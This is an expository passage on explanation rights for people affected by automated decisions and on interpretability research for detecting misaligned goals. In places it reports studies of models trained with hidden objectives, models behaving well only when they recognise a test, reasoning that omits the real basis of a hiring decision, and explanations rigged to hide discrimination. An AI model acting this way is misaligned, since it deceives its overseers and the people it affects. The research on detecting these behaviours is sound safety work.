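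The calculation can still mislead her, because changing one fact may change another. Suppose she finds a new job that pays €40,000. She would score exactly 6 if nothing else changed, but a new job resets her years in the job to zero, so she scores 8 − 3 + 0 = 5 and the bank refuses her again. She would have needed €45,000. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that recourse should therefore rest on a causal model of how a person's circumstances affect one another, which a bank would struggle to build from application forms alone.

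The bank may also retrain its model while she is saving to pay the debt. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examine assumptions of this kind in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). They also point out that there are usually many true counterfactuals, and that whoever chooses which one to disclose has some power over what the applicant does next.

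Recourse takes the bank's records and rules as given. If the €10,000 debt belongs to someone else with the same name, she needs a correction, not a repayment plan. If the rule about years in a job works against women returning from parental leave, she may have a discrimination complaint. An attribution might draw her attention to the debt, but it would not show her how the rule treats other people.

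### The dispute over European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person express her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

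Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, mentions an explanation of automated decisions, such as the refusal of an online credit application, but Article 22 does not. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Articles 13 to 15 are binding and entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, concluded that the law entitled people to learn how a system works in general, but not why it had decided as it did about them. Legislators had considered putting explanations of individual decisions in the binding text, but left them in the recital. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to inform people when it collects their data, before there is any decision to explain.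 Article 15 lets people ask later, but describes the information they can get in the same words. The three authors considered the lack of a right to explanation a weakness in the law and suggested ways to strengthen it.

Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, who usually has no technical training, and that it should at least let her exercise her other rights. She cannot contest a decision if she has no idea what it was based on. They also doubted that explaining a system is so easy to separate from explaining a single decision, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can often work out why it produced a given result, as with the three-part score above.

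Both sides were reading the same few clauses, but one gave more weight to the wording and drafting history and the other to the purpose. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. She went to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more.

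The agency had told CK little of use. It had sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this score indicated very good credit, although the assessment used for the phone contract had led to her refusal. An expert appointed by the court thought the agency should hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check what she was told. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this EU law required.

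The Court reasoned from the law's purpose, much as Selbst and Powles had. It held that the information exists mainly to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, and that Article 15 gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result in their case. However complex the process, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them.

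For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims such a secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

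The ruling left CK with a problem that had worried the Vienna judges. A false account would breach the duty to describe the principles actually applied, but a person who receives only a short counterfactual cannot easily tell that it is false. She can check her own data, which a separate part of Article 15 entitles her to see, but she may have to persuade an authority or a judge to check the logic.

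The right also depends on access requests, and the rules for those may change. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amending the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Digital Rulebook* (2026) that organisations could treat a request as excessive if they can show abusive intent, such as sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm. On that description, a single request like CK's should be safe. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

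### When the AI Act's right to explanation applies

The EU's AI Act contains a second right, whose wording the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, with one category excluded. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

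Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the bank's model. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. If an employee reads the score and then signs the refusal, the applicant might have no claim under the GDPR but still have one under the AI Act. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes the Article 86 right as relevant only where the GDPR does not already provide an explanation.

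The right's start date is harder to establish. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published shortly before then, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the general date, so on the face of the text the right has applied since 2 August 2026.

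But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum confirms in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The bank could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, and that she therefore has no right to an explanation under the Act before December 2027. The recital that gives the reasons for the delay does not mention Article 86 or resolve this question.

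Another amended provision, Article 111(2), may delay the right for much longer. If a high-risk system is already in use before Chapter III takes effect, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. On a literal reading, a private bank that starts using its model in 2027 and never redesigns it might not have to give explanations under Article 86 at all.

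BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups that had campaigned for Article 86, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The Court of Justice applied the same standard to the GDPR.

### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it. If the explanation matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the person reading it can't tell which cases those are.

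She also disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. She finds that for tables of meaningful facts, such as loan applications, accuracy often differs little or not at all once the data are carefully prepared. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest for a man aged 18 to 20, for someone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

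A simple model also makes it easier to find mistakes in the information it uses. COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A defendant could check the facts behind the three rules in a minute.

Her argument is strong for the bank, whose data are of the kind she describes. It is weaker for models that process text or images, where she presents interpretable designs as a promising but harder research problem. Companies also have a commercial reason to resist; Dun & Bradstreet, for example, appealed to trade secrets. And understanding a model does not always help a person get a different result. A 19-year-old man can see why the three rules count against him, but he cannot change the result except by waiting until he is 21. He can still contest the rules by asking why a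 court should hold his sex against him.

Suppose the bank keeps its opaque model and produces explanations with a post-hoc method. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues consider this situation in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). A developer who uses such a method to find faults in her own model has reason to want an accurate answer, but a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has different interests from that person. The bank also chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data, among other things. For complex models, these choices can lead to different explanations, and there is usually no agreed fact about which one is correct. The bank can pick the explanation that suits it without stating anything demonstrably false, as it could when choosing between the two baselines above. Bordt and colleagues conclude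 that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for the transparency that such laws aim at, and that other measures would often achieve those aims better.

A model can also be deliberately built to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues, demonstrated this for two popular attribution methods. Both methods feed a model many artificially altered inputs and observe how its output changes. These inputs often look unlike those of any real person, so Slack and colleagues built models that could recognise them. The models discriminated by race or gender on real cases but used a harmless feature on the altered inputs. The attributions then often named the harmless feature as the main reason for the model's decisions. One of the datasets consisted of German loan records.

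Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and two of their earlier co-authors trained models that seemed to offer different groups equally easy recourse. After a slight change to the inputs, the search for counterfactuals found much easier recourse for the members of one group. These experiments show what a dishonest company could do, but not how many do it. Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on anyone cheating, which makes it more troubling for the law.

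Researchers have also made broad claims about what explanations do for fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (2024), by Luca Deck, Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues, sorts such claims from 175 articles into seven types. It finds that the claims are often vague or simplistic, unclear about which idea of fairness they rely on, or beyond what the methods can do. It recommends treating explanation as one of many tools and specifying which method is supposed to help whom with what.

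*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 267 participants judged an imagined loan procedure. An explanation made participants regard the information they received as fairer, and a way to contest the decision made them regard the procedure as fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight had an effect. But a procedure can seem fair without being fair, and a bank might be content with an explanation that merely reduces complaints.

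An applicant who contests a refusal also depends on the employee who reviews it. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl asked participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies, with recommendations from a model and highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights did not help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants overrode more of the model's stereotyped recommendations when the highlighted words were obviously connected with gender, but tended to accept stereotyped mistakes when the words seemed relevant to the job. A loan officer given a plausible list of reasons might likewise uphold a bad refusal.

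None of these experiments followed real applicants to see whether an explanation helped them correct an error, win a challenge or get a loan. The ethics community's own reasoning implies that explanations should be judged by these outcomes.

### Success without understanding the model

The test of an explanation is therefore whether the affected person can use it to contest or change the decision. Nobody has to understand the model's internal computation. Suppose a clerk who knows nothing about machine learning finds that the €10,000 debt belongs to someone else, deletes it and runs the application again. The applicant now scores 7 and gets her loan. The explanation succeeded if it led her to the incorrect entry.

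Conversely, engineers using mechanistic interpretability might one day trace every internal step by which a large credit model reached its score, but the applicant would be no better off if the bank had no appeals procedure and wouldn't disclose the findings. The Court of Justice's ruling suggests that even sending her the full account would not satisfy the law unless someone made it short and clear enough for her to use.

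A benchmark built on this test would need human participants. It might measure how many refused applicants find a mistake that researchers have planted in their files, how many justified challenges succeed, and how much effort it takes people to get a different answer. It would also have to measure delay. In CK's case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and that decision became final. When the Court of Justice answered the Vienna judges in February 2025, they still had to determine what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her.

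## Interpretability as a way to detect misaligned goals

Safety researchers want to examine a model's internal computation because they doubt they can learn enough from testing its behaviour. They worry mainly about misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model that could recognise a test might behave well until the test was over, and asking more test questions would not reveal the problem. An unintended aim might still leave traces in the calculations that produce the model's answers, and researchers can look for them through mechanistic interpretability, the study of these calculations.

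*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits Chris Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. A 2021 definition compares the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. To detect a hidden goal, researchers would need to understand enough of a model to predict what it will do when nobody is testing it, which might not require reconstructing all of it.

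### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer of the network, the model represents each token as an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the next layer transforms. Researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and have found that concepts often correspond to directions in this space. For example, activations for text about women may lie further along some direction than activations for text about men.

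Researchers who already know which concept they want can find its direction with a probe. They collect texts labelled with the concept, such as honest and dishonest statements, run them through the model and record the activations. Then they train a simple classifier on those activations:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is an activation, w is the direction the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the probe is usually right about new statements, the activations contain information about honesty.

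A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that critics faulted early work on probes for lacking proper baselines. Many badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained model. Researchers also need labelled examples to train a probe, so they cannot train one to detect a goal they do not suspect.

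A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ

Each vᵢ is a feature of length 1, fᵢ(x) is its strength in this activation, and b is a constant. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and b is zero. The autoencoder could build it from the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strengths of 3 and 4 and a total of 7. If it had learned the feature (0.6, 0.8), it could use that feature alone, with a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty, so training favours sets of features in which only a few are needed for each activation.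 The researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

Features are more useful once researchers know what they cause. A circuit is a small part of the network that accounts for most of some behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, find circuits made of features by measuring what happens when they change one feature at a time. In their example, the inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the measure m is how much the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. They run the model on the first input but give one feature the value it has for the second. The feature's effect is

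IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where a is the feature's value, x_clean is the first input and a_patch is the value taken from the second. A large effect means that the feature helps to cause the choice of verb. Testing every feature this way would take too long, so they estimate the effects from the slope of m with respect to each feature, then keep the features and connections whose effects exceed a threshold.

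They tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", the verb that follows has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detected whether the main subject was singular or plural. Others detected the start of the clause about the managers and helped carry the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb. Fewer than 100 features and leftover error terms explained most of the model's performance on such tasks. A circuit built from neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

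### How well the methods find hidden aims

Researchers know the right answer for verb agreement in advance, but to test whether a method can detect a hidden aim, they have to train one into a model deliberately. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) reports one such exercise, called an "auditing game". Samuel Marks, who worked on it and on the circuits paper, later discussed it on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers. Methods based on sparse autoencoders had at first seemed the best for this task, but Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also proved effective. He concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than researchers had realised. Only auditors who have the training data can use this alternative.

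His comments were part of a debate about disappointing results from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They had trained both kinds of detector on prompts that included some jailbreaks, then tested them on new ones. They expected a detector that relied on a few meaningful features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, but it didn't. The autoencoders did help the team find misleading patterns in its dataset quickly, although Smith and colleagues thought they could have found these by simpler means with more time.

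The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being, partly because of its probing experiment. Other groups had also reported failures on related tasks, and most of the successes involved rather narrow or contrived problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple alternatives also matched autoencoders at spotting misleading correlations and poor data, but did not rule out that autoencoders might be useful for other tasks.

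Marks disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. He argued that even if an autoencoder divided every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might still be no better at detecting new jailbreaks. The experiment would then be evidence against one use of interpretability rather than against the autoencoders themselves. The objection to the probing result is fair, but it does not explain why successes elsewhere were so rare.

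*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the features. The researchers created artificial data from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones an autoencoder recovered. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction while missing most of the features researchers want to find. Real activations may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of the true features in a real model to check against.

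In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which takes another approach. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for estimating which words an activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculate how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ would affect the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They average this over positions and a thousand prompts:

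J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for the token at position t. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step produces a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects the words the activation generally makes the model more likely to mention, not only its effect in one text.

The researchers tried the lens on two models that they describe as trained to misbehave. One had learned to exploit biases in reward models, which score outputs during training, and its lists included "reward" and "bias". The other tended to write malicious code, and its lists included "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, the lens also produced words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model was representing the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model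 sometimes showed malicious behaviour that the test had not revealed.

That last result is close to what safety researchers hope for, because it suggests that a model's good behaviour in a test may depend on recognising that it is being tested. But "secretly" is easier to interpret for someone who already knows that the model writes malicious code. A stricter trial would give auditors an unlabelled mix of ordinary and misaligned models and count false alarms as well as successes. In its basic form, the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network's layers.

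### Two investigations of one hiring model

Suppose a company uses a language model to read job applications and decide who gets an interview. A rejected applicant asks why. Like the refused borrower, she needs an explanation she can use to contest or change the decision, and she has to get it from a company that may not want to be challenged.

The developer's auditor is also investigating the model before its release. She suspects that training has taught it to choose applicants its human reviewers will approve of rather than those best able to do the job. Even if the company is honest with her, the model's behaviour could mislead her, because it might choose well whenever the applications look like a test. Her investigation succeeds if it reveals the unintended aim in time for the developer to correct the model or withhold it.

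If the auditor finds no such aim, the applicant may still have been rejected because the company's software dropped the second page of her application. The auditor's report would be correct but would not help her. The auditor might also find the unintended aim when this applicant was rejected only because she lacked a licence that the law requires for the job. The company could then give her a true and sufficient explanation of her rejection, even though the model should not be on sale.

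Each investigation also needs its own test, so a method could do well on one test without anyone having tried it on the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give how machines reason as an example of a problem that the two communities study in silos. Some techniques have nevertheless spread from one community to the other, especially those for finding and removing information about gender and race.

### Removing a protected attribute

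*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for removing information about attributes such as gender from a model's internal representations, to stop classifiers from using them in decisions about hiring or loans. Deleting the word "she" from an application is not enough, because a model may represent gender in many less obvious ways.

Their method begins with a linear classifier trained to predict gender from the representations. This classifier finds a direction w, and the method removes whatever lies along it:

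x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

If w is (1, 0), for example, the point (4, 2) becomes (0, 2). A new classifier may still predict gender from what remains, so the researchers train one, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

They first tried this on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Originally, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the 7,500 words with the strongest male associations from the 7,500 with the strongest female associations. After 35 rounds of removal, accuracy fell to 49.3 percent. Removing only ten directions found by their method reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten that people had chosen from pairs such as "he" and "she" reduced it only to 80.7 percent. People evidently overlook many of the ways text indicates gender.

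But a small non-linear network could still recover gender with 85 percent accuracy after the 35 rounds. Occupations also largely kept their neighbouring words, so an occupation with strong male associations still tended to lie near other words that originally had male associations. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees only that linear classifiers will fail.

They then tested the method on 393,423 short biographies from the web, using classifiers that predicted each person's profession from 28 possibilities. To measure bias, they compared how often a classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession, such as nursing, and combined the differences across all the professions. With representations from BERT, a widely used language model, the method cut this measure from 0.184 to 0.095 but also reduced accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. With simple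 word counts, the measure fell from 0.203 to 0.124 and accuracy rose from 78.2 to 80.1 percent.

Fairness was a real concern in this work. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had published the biographies and the measure of bias at the main AI ethics conference in 2019, and Ravfogel and colleagues warned that trusting strong claims about such methods could harm people. Even so, they presented the method as a general way to remove information, with bias and fairness as "case studies". They also proposed other uses, including making neural representations easier to interpret.

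Later researchers made the removal more efficient. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the earlier method, and disturbed other relationships between words less. The earlier method still did better on one test of stereotyped associations.

Ravfogel was also among the authors of a successor called LEACE, for "least-squares concept erasure". Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when linear prediction becomes useless. If the average representation is the same for every group, no linear predictor can do better than one that always gives the same answer, as measured by any of a broad class of losses. The converse also holds, so making the averages equal is both necessary and sufficient. LEACE does this while changing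 the representations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

LEACE subtracts the average representation, E[X], and uses the matrix W to rescale the data so that they vary equally in every direction. P then picks out the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Finally, LEACE subtracts that part from the original representation.

Two groups can have equal averages and still be distinguishable. Suppose one group has the value 0 on some dimension, and half of the other group has −1 and half has 1. Both averages are 0, but a classifier that ignores the minus sign could separate the groups perfectly. Averages that are equal overall can also differ within professions. Suppose women average 1 among nurses and −1 among engineers, while men show the reverse pattern. With equal numbers in each category, the overall averages for women and men are both 0, although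 gender is easy to predict among nurses alone. An employer hiring nurses would need the protection to hold among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed this problem and modified their method to train on one profession at a time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise distinguishes LEACE's overall guarantee from protection within each class of a task.

LEACE treats fairness and interpretability as equally good reasons for removing a concept. It demonstrates its method by reducing gender bias in BERT's representations and by measuring how much large language models rely on parts of speech. The two applications use the same mathematics, but neither depends on the other's results. Removing the concept is the aim in the fairness application, while in the interpretability application it is a way to test whether a model uses the concept. If a model gets much worse at predicting words after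 it loses information about nouns and verbs, it was probably using that information.

### Gender bias as a substitute for misalignment

Marks, Rager and colleagues used the same collection of biographies for a different purpose in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The classifier could get every training example right by using gender, and nothing in the labels showed that it should use profession instead. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

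As expected, the classifier had mostly learned gender. It identified profession with 61.9 percent accuracy overall and only 24.4 percent for the group it handled worst. The researchers found 67 features in its circuit, interpreted each one by hand and judged 55 to be irrelevant to a person's profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women. Switching off the 55 features raised accuracy to 88.5 percent overall and 76.0 percent for the worst group. Some further training on the original one-sided data raised it to 93.1 and 89.0 percent. A classifier trained on the balanced data, with the correct professions, reached 93.0 and 91.9 percent.

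This was an impressive improvement without any new labelled examples, but it depended on people recognising which features were irrelevant. That is fairly easy when the features represent female pronouns or nursing, but may be much harder when they represent an unfamiliar aim.

The paper uses such an extreme case partly because misalignment could pose the same problem. When people train a capable model by rating its answers, the answers they approve of may also be the good ones throughout the training data. Researchers then cannot tell from the labels whether the model has learned to be helpful or to win approval, just as they could not tell whether the classifier had learned profession or gender. They would need some other way to find and remove the wrong aim.

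Marks made this purpose explicit in the 2025 discussion. He was impressed that interpretability had been used to remove a known gender bias without any data that isolated gender, but he doubted that it was useful for discovering the bias. He thought that most of interpretability's value would lie in similar problems, where developers want to control part of a model's reasoning but cannot collect examples that separate it from the rest. Another researcher doubted that such problems would be common in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting this data as into interpretability.

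Marks also acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well in this test. The task had therefore been easier than he expected, and he became less confident that the interpretability method would work on harder ones. An ethics researcher would welcome the simple remedy because it reduces the bias with less work, but Marks saw it as a setback because he was using gender bias to stand for a problem that deleting words could not solve. This difference shows that fairness was a convenient test case in the experiment.

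### Hiring bias as a problem in its own right

A year later, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied bias in a setting much closer to actual use, where language models decide whether to interview a job applicant. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and compared how often a model approved an interview. Economists have long used the same design to measure discrimination by human employers.

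Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated its bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this in simple tests with four different instructions. But the instructions stopped working reliably when they added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap between Black and white applicants' interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small, an open model. The gap was 6 to 9 points for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when the prompt described Meta. Making the models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt added that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get through.

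Wherever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's description were responsible, but the bias was about as large after they removed those phrases, and they did not find the cause.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal their bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, chose to interview Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing only the signs of race or gender changed the decision, but the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Keyword searches and a review by another model also found no mention of them in the other models' justifications.

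An employer might honestly pass the model's stated reasons on to a rejected applicant, who would get a sensible-sounding account that omitted the factor that changed the decision. An auditor who monitored the same reasoning for signs of an unintended aim would also miss that factor. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable in tasks that a model can only do by working through the steps than in résumé screening, where plausible reasons are easy to produce.

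Their remedy resembles the earlier concept-removal methods. They ran the models on artificial scenarios that differed in the race or gender of the person described, and compared the average activations for the two groups to find a direction for each attribute. For an attribute d with direction u_d, they set b_d halfway between the two groups' average positions. While the model processes an application, they replace each activation v with

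v′ = v − Σ_d (v · u_d − b_d) u_d

If the average position along the gender direction is 5 for women and 1 for men, b_d is 3. Considering that direction alone, the edit moves every applicant to 3. The researchers chose this midpoint because setting the value to zero had badly damaged some of the models.

In the realistic tests, the edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may signal things besides race, but an edit based on race alone greatly reduced the gap. The edit lowered three of the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points, and the fourth's by 3.7.

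Karvonen and Marks set out to solve a fairness problem, a difference in who gets interviews, and urged companies already using AI in hiring to consider their remedy. They also tested whether a model's written reasoning can expose unwanted behaviour, as safety researchers had proposed. Both ethics and safety researchers could use these results without changing their research questions.

It is not yet a full account of fair hiring. The tests covered only two racial categories and two genders, usually without a detailed job description, and did not follow applicants through a real hiring process. The edit requires access to a model's internal activations, so the researchers applied it only to open models. An employer that rents a closed model would need the developer to make the edit. An applicant rejected after the edit could be more confident that her name had not counted against her, but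 she would still need an explanation to find the missing page of her application.

### A split within interpretability research

Techniques moved between fields more easily than researchers did. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities that study the internals of language models. One grew out of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. Its researchers were publishing analyses of language networks by 2016 and founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018. The other began with Olah's work on image networks and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members came from outside the field, often because they believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding models better could reduce the danger.

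Until mid-2023 most of the newer community's research appeared on blogs, internet forums and chat channels, or at invitation-only workshops. Some safety researchers opposed publishing at all, in case the results helped others build dangerous systems. Many language researchers did not know this work existed. When it began to appear at academic conferences, they complained that the newcomers were reinventing probes and other established methods without citing the earlier work.

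According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the word "mechanistic" now has four meanings. The strictest covers research that identifies the causes of a model's output in its internal representations, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also mean work by people from the newer community, whatever methods they use, or even all interpretability research. Ravfogel's probes and a safety researcher's sparse autoencoder could both fail to meet the strict definition if neither researcher tested what the model actually uses. Under the definition based on community, only the safety researcher's work would count.

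This division between two groups of interpretability researchers does not coincide with the one between ethics and safety. The two groups seem to have had more varied motives than the goal of AI safety that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes as uniting them. Ravfogel and colleagues were concerned with fairness and with general control over representations, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list curiosity, social responsibility and better tools among the motives that the groups share. Still, the history helps to explain how safety researchers could become familiar with a method for removing gender but not with the concerns of people facing discrimination.

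Some researchers have worked with both communities. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, publicly criticised a paper on controlling language models, saying it ignored years of earlier research. He also invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to the workshop and co-authored *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on risks from advanced AI, partly funded his work on it through a grant for alignment research.

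Saphra and Wiegreffe expect some researchers to continue even if the safety community loses interest in mechanistic interpretability, but warn that many could leave and some funding could disappear. A grant from Open Philanthropy supported Karvonen's work on hiring bias. If such funders support interpretability mainly because it might reveal misalignment, future studies of hiring bias may depend on whether interpretability still looks like a good way to detect misalignment.

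## Value specification as choosing the right target and choosing who sets it

An auditor can recognise an unintended aim in a model only if somebody has specified the intended one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, divides the task of specifying it into two questions. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative question is which values or principles to encode, if any, and who has the right to decide when people disagree.

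For the bank, the technical question is how to get a model to pursue sound and lawful lending. The normative question is how much risk the bank should take on applicants with irregular incomes, and whether the bank, a regulator or the applicants should ultimately decide this. Research on value alignment has mostly addressed the technical question, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025).

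### Two vocabularies for a bad proxy

Both communities know that a measurable stand-in can differ from the thing people care about. On the safety side, Amodei and colleagues, in their 2016 list of problems, describe designers who choose the wrong formal objective, so that maximising it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. This is reward misspecification. Suppose V(a) is how good a behaviour a really is and R(a) is the reward it earns. Training looks for

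a* = arg max_a R(a)

and the reward is misspecified if V(a*) is much lower than the designer could have had from some other behaviour. In reward hacking, a system exploits the difference between the two: a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might simply close its eyes.

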